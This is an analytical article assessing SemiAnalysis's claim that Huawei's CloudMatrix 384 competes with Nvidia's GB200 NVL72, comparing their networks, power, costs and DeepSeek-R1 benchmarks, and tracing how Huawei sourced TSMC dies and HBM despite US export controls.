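# SemiAnalysis's April 2025 claim that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 rivals Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

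## What SemiAnalysis claimed and how the Huawei system works

Huawei, a Chinese technology company, builds the CloudMatrix 384, a computer for training and running large AI models, from 384 of its own Ascend 910C processors. Its American counterpart is the GB200 NVL72, in which Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, links 72 of its Blackwell processors. On 16 April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The article acknowledged that each Huawei chip is far weaker than each Nvidia chip, but argued that the Huawei system as a whole "competes directly" with Nvidia's and beats it on some measures.

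Li, in *Huawei debuts 'nuclear-grade' AI supernode, but power-hungry design puts cooling to test*, reported for the trade paper DIGITIMES Asia that Huawei had launched the CloudMatrix 384 and was deploying it at a data centre in Wuhu. SemiAnalysis's contribution was the comparison with Nvidia's system, which was still being cited in July 2025, after Huawei showed the machine in Shanghai. That month the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, in *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System to rival Nvidia's most advanced AI*, named SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, as the expert behind the claim. The blog also quoted Huawei, which cited "early reports" as its source for the machine's advantage and gave the same computing and memory figures as SemiAnalysis, so its statement adds little independent confirmation.

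Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020 and still runs it. The firm sells research, industry models and consulting to AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. Its newsletter has more than 250,000 subscribers, most of whom pay nothing. Full access costs $500 a year, but the firm earns more from selling reports and data to technology and investment firms, as Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* explains. Patel told The Information, for *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that Nvidia once temporarily barred him from its events over an early disclosure, but in 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised him from the stage. The firm does not seem partisan toward Nvidia or Huawei, though much of what it sells is estimates, and some of its customers are investors.

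The CloudMatrix post is also only partly public. The free portion contains the headline claim, the argument about electricity and an account of where the parts came from, but ends before the breakdowns of network, power and cost. Those figures circulate mainly through press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and second-hand summaries, which have introduced errors. Tom's Hardware, for example, described the system's optical modules as 800-gigabit parts, while SemiAnalysis had written 400.

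### Chips, memory and the two networks

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, while Huawei calls its own NPUs. "Chip" can mean either a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device that goes onto a circuit board. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI, so designers fit more computing into a package by putting several dies side by side. Blackwell and the Ascend 910C both have two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory dies placed right beside the compute dies and connected to them by thousands of tiny wires. Without fast memory, a fast compute die sits idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly.

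No single package can hold a large model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Huawei uses as its showcase, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 671 gigabytes of memory, and an Ascend 910C has 128. Engineers must therefore split the model across chips, and how they split it determines how much data the chips have to exchange. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer and computes part of that layer's output, and the chips must combine their parts before the next layer can start. In expert parallelism, which suits models made of many specialised sub-networks ("experts"), each chip holds a few experts, and every token, or fragment of text, must be sent to the right experts and back. Data parallelism requires far less communication, because groups of chips hold whole copies of the model and exchange results only at the end of each training step.

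*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 97% of the training traffic for an in-house Huawei model with two trillion parameters to tensor parallelism and a related method that splits long texts across chips. Data parallelism accounted for 1.3%. Communication takes up between 30% and 45% of a cluster's training time and 10% to 40% of the time it spends running models, according to figures from earlier work collected in *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

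AI clusters therefore use two networks. A scale-up network connects a limited group of chips so tightly that they can work almost as one machine, and a slower scale-out network connects those groups to one another. Epoch AI notes that in the current form of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in the rack but only 100 beyond it. Programmers try hard to keep heavy traffic within the scale-up group. A larger group gives them more room to do so, and SemiAnalysis saw the size of Huawei's group as its advantage.

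### "A generation behind" and "a generation ahead"

Patel and his co-authors judged Huawei's chips to be a generation behind, but they rated its scale-up system "arguably a generation ahead" of anything then sold by Nvidia or AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. They argued that having five times as many chips as the GB200 NVL72 more than makes up for each chip having a third of the performance. This makes Huawei's system about 1.7 times as fast on paper, but it uses roughly four times the power.

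The second half of the claim is only about the scale-up system, in which Huawei joins 384 chips and Nvidia joins 72. It doesn't cover how fast real models run, and it doesn't mean Huawei is ahead in AI hardware generally, though a hurried reader could take it that way.

Patel and colleagues called the CloudMatrix 384's power draw "relevant but not a limiting factor in China", arguing that the country is constrained by silicon but not by power. They cited the growth of the Chinese grid, which since 2011 has added as much capacity as the entire US grid has, much of it coal, and China's solar, wind and hydro fleets, which are the world's largest. They reasoned that if electricity is plentiful, a designer can spread the chips out and connect them with optical links instead of squeezing everything into one dense rack.

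This holds up well on running costs. Tom's Hardware gave 559 kilowatts for the Huawei system and 145 for Nvidia's, and a Chinese electricity price as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions. At that price, a CloudMatrix running at full power all year would use about $270,000 of electricity, some $200,000 more than the Nvidia rack. The picture is more mixed on cooling. heise online listed it as a drawback in *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, and the Huawei system does produce much more heat in total. But its 559 kilowatts are spread over 16 racks, an average of 35 kilowatts per rack against 145 in Nvidia's one, so the heat is easier to remove from each rack.

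If China is short of silicon, the CloudMatrix is an odd design, because it uses more than five times as many of the scarce parts as an NVL72. One CloudMatrix contains 768 compute dies and 3,072 stacks of HBM, while one NVL72 contains 144 and 576. Huawei is using these extra parts, along with China's abundant power, to gain performance. SemiAnalysis's explanation was that Huawei had obtained large numbers of the parts abroad, which is a claim about supply and needs its own evidence.

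### From one chip to sixteen racks

Huawei published its own description of the machine in June 2025, in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls the chip simply the Ascend 910, but it is the same two-die package. Each node has eight of these packages, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs (general-purpose processors) and seven switch chips. Each rack holds four nodes, so the system's 48 nodes and 384 accelerators fill twelve racks. Four more racks contain only switches.

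That makes 16 racks, while the Nvidia system fits in one. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists the contents of that rack as 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 switches. Comparing the two systems therefore means comparing 16 racks with one, although writers often call the CloudMatrix "rack-scale" too, as the SemiAnalysis post does.

Huawei's scale-up network, which it calls the Unified Bus, has two tiers of switches. The seven switch chips in each node form the first tier. The second tier, in the four switch racks, has seven separate sub-planes, each with 16 switch chips that have 48 ports apiece. When an accelerator in node 1 sends data to one in node 40, it passes the data to one of the seven switches on its own board, say the third. That switch has 16 outgoing links, one to each chip in the third sub-plane. Each of those chips has one port for each of the 48 nodes, so any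 of them can forward the data to the third switch in node 40, which delivers it. Every trip between nodes crosses three switches, whether the nodes are in the same rack or at opposite ends of the row.

The network also has no oversubscription: the links leaving a node can carry as much as the node's chips can put into them, so all 48 nodes can send at full speed at once. This takes a great deal of hardware. Counting both tiers, the machine needs 448 switch chips. (One widely copied summary of the paywalled analysis describes a single flat tier of switches. Huawei's paper settles the point.)

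Measurements differ on how closely the CloudMatrix 384 comes to working as one big machine. Zuo and colleagues reported that moving from links inside a node to links between nodes reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Hu and colleagues, a group from Chinese universities and Huawei, later measured a larger difference. Bandwidth fell about 12%, from 170 gigabytes a second between two accelerators in the same node to 150 between nodes, and the delay tripled from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. The two groups may well have measured different things, but Hu and colleagues wrote their communication software to allow for the slower paths. They also found that an accelerator die has to devote 24 of its 48 vector cores, the units that handle simpler arithmetic, to moving data before it gets close to the network's full speed. Even so, the 12% drop in bandwidth between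 nodes is far smaller than the ninefold drop between Nvidia racks.

### Why the machine runs on light

Copper cable would have been cheaper, and it needs no conversion and almost no power. But Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that copper reaches two metres at most at these speeds, which confines a scale-up group to one rack or perhaps two. Nvidia designed the NVL72 around that limit, with 5,184 copper cables inside a single rack. Even if Huawei could pack its chips as tightly as Nvidia does, 384 of them would fill more than five racks.

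So the links between nodes have to be optical. A pluggable module called a transceiver sits at each end of an optical fibre and turns the electrical signal into light or back again. An ordinary transceiver contains a signal processor that cleans up the electrical signal first, and in some designs that processor uses about half the module's power. Huawei uses linear pluggable optics (LPO), which omit this processor and have the switch chip drive the light source directly.

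SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 of these modules in one system, each carrying 400 gigabits a second, and gave a figure of 14 transceivers per chip in its subtitle. Fourteen for each of the 384 chips makes 5,376. The remaining 1,536 belong to the scale-out network, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?*, a second-hand summary of the analysis. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, a separate account of the cabling that uses Huawei's product name for the same machine, supports the split. It gives each node 56 optical ports for the scale-up network, or seven per chip, and every fibre needs a second module at the switch end, which brings the total to 14 per chip.

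Inside a node, the accelerators and the first tier of switches share a board and exchange data electrically. Data leaving the node travels by fibre, even to another node in the same rack, because the second-tier switches are in different cabinets. The scale-up network can fairly be described as having no copper cables, but neither the SemiAnalysis subtitle, "100% Optics, 0% Copper", nor Epoch AI's description of copper within each rack and optics between racks is quite accurate.

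According to the Architects' Tech Alliance summary, each optical module draws about 6.5 watts and costs less than $200. On those figures, the full set draws roughly 45 kilowatts and costs up to $1.4 million. That is a lot of power for cabling. Jensen Huang justified using copper in the NVL72 by saying that optics would have used 20 kilowatts. But the modules account for only 8% of the CloudMatrix's total power, and without them it would still draw about three and a half times as much as Nvidia's system. The rest of the extra power presumably goes mainly to the CloudMatrix's large number of older-generation chips.

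Reliability looks like the harder problem. Huawei puts the usual annual failure rate at 0.4% on a sales page for its optical modules, which for 6,912 modules means about 28 failures a year, or one every 13 days. Patel and colleagues (2026) report that Meta found a higher rate in the field for a different type of 400-gigabit transceiver, with one failure per 500,000 to one million hours of operation. At that rate, a CloudMatrix would lose a module every three to six days.

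Optical links can also cause trouble without failing outright. Heng Liao, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, told a chip conference in August 2025 that optical links in a 512-chip system flicker 3.9 times a day. A flicker of more than a tenth of a second can bring down a processor, because chips in this kind of network read one another's memory directly and can lock up while they wait. In *UB-mesh*, Liao (2025) proposed spare lanes and paired modules that resend the lost data by another route, and expected a hundredfold improvement. Engineers can manage the problem this way, but a rack wired with copper mostly avoids it.

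### The machine Nvidia did not build

Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, the DGX H100 NVL256, or "Ranger", which was to join 256 of its earlier H100 GPUs through optical links and two tiers of switches. It never put the design into production. Patel and colleagues write in the CloudMatrix post that this was because all the transceivers and the second tier of switches made Ranger too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

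This complicates the phrase "a generation ahead". Huawei did improve on Ranger in one respect. The earlier design could carry only half of its traffic between servers at full speed, according to the component vendor FiberMall, and the CloudMatrix has no such bottleneck. But Nvidia knew how to build a large optical scale-up system and decided it wasn't worthwhile, then found that 72 much stronger chips connected by copper were enough. Huawei's chips are weak enough that it needs hundreds of them to reach the same total. If SemiAnalysis is right about the Chinese grid, Nvidia's objection about power largely doesn't apply there, but its objections about cost and reliability still do.

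In March 2025, a month before the SemiAnalysis post, Liao and colleagues at Huawei published the design that was to follow the CloudMatrix network. It connects neighbouring chips directly with short electrical cables and uses optics only for long distances. They estimate that it needs 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional fully switched network. They gave cost as a reason for the design, and added that electrical cables are "more stable than optical modules".

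## Specifications and tests: does the comparison hold?

SemiAnalysis's headline ratios are easy to reproduce, because most of them compare per-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips. The specification tables that Tom's Hardware took from the post list 780 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) for an Ascend 910C and 2,500 for a Blackwell GPU. Both figures are for dense arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used in training. "Dense" means the figures don't include any speedup from skipping zeros in the data. The totals are about 300 petaflops for the CloudMatrix's 384 chips and 180 for the NVL72's 72.

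| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 compute | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, all chips | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

SemiAnalysis used 180 petaflops, the dense BF16 figure for Nvidia's rack. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 360, which would put the rack ahead of Huawei's, but that figure assumes that half the numbers in the model are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced this feature several generations ago and that nobody used it, because it meant pruning and retraining the model. The dense figure is therefore the right one to compare.

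The power figures are less settled. Tom's Hardware reported that the CloudMatrix used 3.9 times the power and 2.3 times more power per unit of compute. The post by Patel and colleagues now gives 4.1 and 2.5, though its subtitle gives 2.6 for the second figure. If the Nvidia rack still draws 145 kilowatts, a ratio of 4.1 would put the CloudMatrix at about 595 kilowatts. These differences are too small to affect the argument, but the ratios may appear differently in other sources.

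### Equal power, equal space, equal price

Comparing one system with one system is slightly arbitrary, since Huawei could have put more or fewer than 384 chips in its system. The 559 kilowatts that one CloudMatrix draws would run 3.9 Nvidia racks, which would provide about 694 petaflops, or 2.3 times what the CloudMatrix offers. Huawei's lead in memory would disappear too, as the Nvidia racks would have 53 terabytes against 49, and 2,220 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth against 1,229. However, the roughly 278 Nvidia GPUs would sit in separate scale-up groups of up to 72 rather than in a single group.

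Nvidia's advantage in floor space is even larger. The CloudMatrix has about 19 petaflops per rack, counting its four racks of switches, and the NVL72 has 180.

Price is harder to compare because the best available figure for the Huawei system is third-hand. TrendForce gives $8 million, citing Igor's Lab, which cites the Financial Times. For Nvidia, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that a very large cloud company pays $3.1 million for the rack, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. At those prices, $8 million buys 370 to 465 petaflops from Nvidia, compared with 300 from Huawei. It buys less memory from Nvidia (28 to 36 terabytes) than from Huawei, and about the same memory bandwidth. So the CloudMatrix looks moderately expensive for its computing power and cheap for its memory, though an error of $1–2 million in the Huawei price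 would change that.

These comparisons measure how efficient Huawei's engineering is. They are less useful to Chinese buyers, who cannot get the GB200 NVL72, as Tom's Hardware pointed out.

### Fewer bits per number

SemiAnalysis compared the machines using 16-bit numbers. Companies often run trained models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, because halving the size of the numbers lets a chip calculate roughly twice as fast and reduces the memory the model needs. The Ascend 910C can use 8-bit integers (INT8), but it has no native support for 8-bit floating point (FP8) or any 4-bit format.

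Huawei's system still leads at 8 bits. The efficiency figures published by Zuo and colleagues imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second per chip, or 578 petaops for the full system. SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 teraflops of dense FP8 for each Blackwell GPU, or 360 petaflops per rack, so Huawei's peak is 1.6 times as high. Nvidia leads at 4 bits because its rack reaches 720 petaflops, while the CloudMatrix has to keep running at 8 bits and is still limited to 578 petaops.

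That matters because 4-bit models don't seem to be noticeably worse. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported negligible loss of accuracy with a mostly 4-bit version of DeepSeek's model on Nvidia's rack. LMSYS is the group that published these results for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Huawei's INT8 version scored about the same as DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks.

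### What happened when people ran DeepSeek-R1

Real workloads fall well short of peak figures. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, because engineers have tuned it carefully on both machines. A language model runs in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the system reads the whole prompt at once, so speed depends mostly on arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and must read the model's weights and cached data from the conversation from memory at every step, so speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

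Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, ran the model on 256 of a CloudMatrix's 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Their abstract reports 6,688 tokens a second per chip for prefill, but this is a projection that assumes perfectly even work across the model's experts. The system as they configured it reached 5,655. For decode they reported 1,943 tokens a second per chip, with each user waiting 49.4 milliseconds per token. The system predicts one extra token at each decode step and then checks it, and the decode figure assumes that 70% of these predictions are right.

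"Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384" also divides throughput by each chip's peak 8-bit computing power to get tokens per second per teraflop. For decode, Huawei scored 1.29, beating every Nvidia result listed, including 1.10 for SGLang on the H100 and 1.17 for DeepSeek's best published profile on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For prefill, Huawei's normal configuration scored 3.76, above SGLang's 3.18 on the H100 but below the 3.96 of DeepSeek's profile on the H800. Huawei beat all the Nvidia prefill results only in a projection that assumed perfectly even distribution of work, which scored 4.45.

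The measure reflects how much of a chip's computing capacity the software uses, not how fast the chip is. In raw tokens per second, the H100 was ahead in both stages. Dividing by compute also favors the Ascend 910C in decode, which depends on memory bandwidth, because the chip has almost as much bandwidth as an H100 but only three-quarters of its 8-bit compute. Dividing by bandwidth instead puts the H100 slightly ahead. More importantly, the H100 and H800 are both from the generation before Blackwell, so the Huawei paper doesn't test SemiAnalysis's claim about the GB200.

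LMSYS reported 7,583 decode tokens a second per GPU on the GB200 NVL72 in June 2025, the month Huawei's paper came out, in the first part of its series. By September, LMSYS's result had risen to 9,087 with the usual mix of 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and 13,386 with a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit. Huawei's result also improved, with its xDeepServe team reporting 2,400 tokens a second per chip in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), at about 50 milliseconds a token and with 90% of the guessed tokens accepted.

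| Decode test | Main number format | Prompt length | Tokens/s per chip | × chips in full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Zuo and colleagues | 8-bit | 4,096 | 1,943 | 746,000 |
| Huawei, xDeepServe team | 8-bit | 2,000 | 2,400 | 922,000 |
| Nvidia, LMSYS | 8-bit | 2,000 | 9,087 | 654,000 |
| Nvidia, LMSYS | 4-bit | 2,000 | 13,386 | 964,000 |

Per chip, Blackwell is about four to six times faster than the Ascend 910C at decode with prompts of the same length, a wider gap than the factor of three in SemiAnalysis's specifications. Per system, Huawei leads by about 40% when both sides use 8-bit numbers, and the two are nearly level when Nvidia uses 4-bit. The system comparison looks similar for prefill, where Huawei's 5,655 tokens a second per chip would give 2.2 million for a full CloudMatrix, against 1.3 million for the Nvidia rack at 8-bit and 1.9 million at 4-bit.

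So the claim that one CloudMatrix competes with one NVL72 holds up on this workload, but CloudMatrix uses much more electricity per token. On the same decode figures, Nvidia's rack produces 2.7 times as many tokens per kilowatt at 8-bit and four times as many at 4-bit.

Most of the full-system numbers are scaled up from tests that used only part of each machine. However, xDeepServe also describes a run across all 384 Ascends, with 46,080 requests in progress at once, and reports the same 2,400 tokens a second per chip. Huawei sped up its test by guessing tokens ahead and LMSYS didn't, which favours Huawei. Batch size favours Nvidia, because LMSYS ran up to 1,408 requests at once, apparently per GPU, which gives each user about ten tokens a second, compared with twenty for Huawei's users. But LMSYS found that cutting the batch to 768 reduced throughput by only about a tenth, so batch size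 explains little of the gap. A separate test also found a large gap. Using vLLM, a rival program to SGLang, engineers from Meta and Nvidia measured 10,100 decode tokens a second per GPU with 2,000-token prompts and answers, the same lengths as in the xDeepServe test.

Nobody in this comparison is neutral. Huawei employees produced the CloudMatrix results, and Nvidia engineers worked on both sets of GB200 results.

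### Where more chips stop helping

Throughput falls when users want faster answers. To cut the wait per token from 50 milliseconds to 15, Zuo and colleagues had to reduce the number of requests per chip from 96 to 8, and each chip's throughput fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538. Multiplied by 384 chips, that is about 207,000 tokens a second.

In May 2026 SemiAnalysis measured Nvidia's rack at a range of speeds for *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. With each user receiving 75 tokens a second, slightly faster than in Huawei's 15-millisecond test, the rack handled 9,379 tokens a second per GPU. Half of those were prompt tokens, which leaves about 340,000 output tokens a second for 72 GPUs. At this speed one Nvidia rack produces more output than the whole CloudMatrix. Shorter prompts, 4-bit numbers and almost a year of extra software work all helped Nvidia, so the exact margin means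 little. But Nvidia's lead at this speed makes sense, because adding chips lets a system serve more people at once but does much less to speed up each person's answer.

Three deployments of DeepSeek-R1 offer some evidence on whether anyone needs a scale-up group of 384, and none of them depended on one that large. In the setup that the xDeepServe team presents as representative of Huawei Cloud's real traffic, the decode group has 64 chips, which would fit inside one Nvidia rack. LMSYS used 48 GPUs for decode and the vLLM engineers used eight. Huawei's larger group is still useful for sharing memory and moving work around, and its network improves on those of older Nvidia clusters. With the model's experts spread over 256 processors, gathering their results took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and 360 on H800 servers.

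### Training, and the software underneath

Training is a harder test, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks. The main public evidence for Huawei is *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), in which the company's Pangu Team trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team achieved 30.0% of the chips' theoretical peak performance (model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU), up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips. It rated the model comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

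That is evidence that Ascend clusters can train large models, but it doesn't test the CloudMatrix. The team chose the model's shape by simulating around 10,000 designs on the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and picking the one that suited the hardware best. It also avoided spreading experts across many chips, which creates the kind of traffic that a large scale-up group handles well. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) applied many of the same software improvements to a smaller model and raised utilisation by 35%.

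For comparison, Patel and Nishball measured 54% utilisation on more than 2,000 H100s training Llama 3 405B. That model uses all its parameters for every token, which makes high utilisation easier, so the gap between 30% and 54% overstates Huawei's disadvantage. It may be more telling that Nvidia's chips also started out well below what they could do. In the same benchmarks, better software alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024 on H100s training an older model.

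Outside users have had the most trouble with Ascend's software. Programmers reach Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of drivers, libraries and tools that most AI software is written for. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which has adapters for popular frameworks such as PyTorch. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing code to CANN "almost friction-free", but Epoch AI describes it as far less mature than CUDA and difficult to work with. Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

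Both accounts could be partly right. Huawei's hand-tuned routines are good. On the attention calculation in DeepSeek's models, CANN used 65.4% of an Ascend's computing power, while DeepSeek's own code used 66.7% of an H800's. But Huawei's specialists wrote those routines for a model they already knew. A lab designing a new model needs hundreds of operations to work well before anyone has tuned them, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that in 2025 they did not, even with Huawei's help. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind but thinks it could catch up as export controls push Chinese labs onto Ascend, since their complaints would show Huawei what to fix.

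Nvidia's system also had problems. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet done a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72. The copper backplane that connects the GPUs was unreliable even after extensive testing, and operators complained that the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor. Nvidia's use of copper had therefore not prevented the reliability problems that come with connecting many chips tightly. When SemiAnalysis made its comparison in April 2025, neither machine had a public record of training a frontier model. Nvidia's problems were easier to overcome, though. Ibarra and colleagues say that its work to fix the backplane is now speeding up production of the next rack.

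### The 2026 successors

That next rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs but doubles the speed of the links between them. In July 2026 CoreWeave, an American cloud company, published early results from a pre-production rack running DeepSeek-R1. They were compared with SemiAnalysis's measurements of the GB300 NVL72, the improved Blackwell rack that followed the GB200. Rubin delivered about twice the throughput per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times at 200. By the autumn the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Rubin hardware in its benchmark, according to its *Inference Serving Configurations*.

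Huawei is responding with a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects 8,192 of its new Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI listed it as due in the fourth quarter of 2026, so it was not yet available when outsiders were already testing Rubin. The Ascend 950 supports 4-bit numbers, which removes one of the 910C's handicaps, and reaches 2 petaflops in that format, or about 16,400 petaflops for the full SuperPoD. Nvidia rates a GB300 NVL72 at 1,080 dense 4-bit petaflops, so on paper the Atlas 950 equals about 15 of those racks, but it needs 128 racks for its accelerators alone.

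The Atlas 950 connects its 8,192 chips differently from the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack, so comparing 8,192 with Nvidia's 72 is not like comparing the CloudMatrix's 384 with 72. In the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, wherever the data is going. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. The Atlas 950 instead has a hierarchy: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that many others may be using.

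This changes the meaning of the bandwidth figure. Each Ascend 950 has one terabyte a second of bandwidth, slightly more than a Blackwell GPU has inside its rack. But Nvidia's figure is the speed at which a GPU can reach the rest of its group, while Huawei's is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network. How fast that data arrives depends on the traffic along the way. Programmers could work around this by keeping heavy communication between neighbouring chips, much as they do when a job spans several Nvidia racks, and models with many small experts may suit the design. The most helpful figure would be the bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other at once, but Huawei has not published it.

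## Where the parts came from and how many systems Huawei could build

How many CloudMatrix systems Huawei can build depends mainly on how many compute dies and HBM stacks it can get. SemiAnalysis said in an April 2025 post that Huawei had bought 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung of South Korea. Patel and colleagues correctly called it a "common misconception" that Huawei's 910C is made in China. The evidence for the number of dies is much better than the evidence for the number of HBM stacks.

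### The TSMC dies

US export controls prohibit TSMC from making chips for Huawei because its factories in Taiwan use equipment that contains American technology. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around this by using another Chinese company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies. They estimate that these wafers provided 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which has one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two.

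TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, reported in October 2024 that it had found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

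In the same Reuters report, published eight days before the SemiAnalysis post, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. His figure agrees with SemiAnalysis's, but neither comes with published order records, and it isn't clear how independent the two are.

Sophgo said in October 2024 that it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it, according to Asia Times. Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines whose co-founder also founded Sophgo, denied involvement too. The matching dies make Sophgo's denial hard to accept as it stands, although they can't establish who passed them on or how.

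TSMC replied only that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. That can be true even if Huawei got TSMC-made chips through another company. TSMC also said in its annual report that there was "no assurance" that compliance problems would not come to light (Taipei Times, 2025).

In its April post, SemiAnalysis reported a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through a company other than Sophgo, but said it couldn't verify this. By September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's network switch chips and data-centre CPUs, with shell companies placing the orders. This would matter for the CloudMatrix, which needs hundreds of both. But the public part of the article gives far less evidence for this claim than there is for the Sophgo dies.

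US officials evidently still saw a problem in late 2026. That November they issued a rule barring chip factories from relying on a customer's own description of how powerful a design is, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

### The fine

The April post also said, incorrectly, that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". Reuters had reported that TSMC *could* face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that the government had taken no public action. The government usually starts by sending a letter that sets out the proposed charges and gives the company 30 days to respond.

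Patel and colleagues described the supposed fine as only twice what TSMC had "profited". But the rule that Reuters described allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and the $500 million was the price of the wafers, not TSMC's profit on them. The figures are still consistent, because the rule permits a penalty above $1 billion only if the sales exceeded $500 million.

There is good evidence that TSMC received no such fine in the next ten months. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, announced a penalty of about $252 million against the equipment maker Applied Materials. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest in the agency's history. The agency had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest.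 No report of such a fine seems to have appeared since. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* repeated the error in October 2025, stating as fact that TSMC had been fined.

### The memory stockpile

Thirteen million HBM stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910C packages, at eight stacks each. In September Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly to China. Seven million of those were supplied in December 2024, between the day the US government announced its controls on HBM and the day it required full compliance. The rest of the total came from other suppliers and by other routes. Most of the stockpile therefore came from early buying rather than smuggling, as the US government had signalled its intentions for months.

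SemiAnalysis was less consistent about who owned this memory. The April post said that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. The September article gave 13 million as the total for China, and said that Samsung's Chinese customers had passed their purchases on to Huawei. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million but assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that Huawei loses a fifth of its chips in packaging. On those assumptions, the memory would be enough for about 1.04 million 910Cs rather than 1.6 million.

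The figure of 13 million is based on SemiAnalysis's data, and Epoch AI doesn't offer a separate count. Samsung and SK Hynix, the other large Korean supplier, said they had stopped doing business with Huawei once the restrictions came in, according to press reports relayed by SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum. Like TSMC's statement, their statements don't rule out sales to companies that then supplied Huawei.

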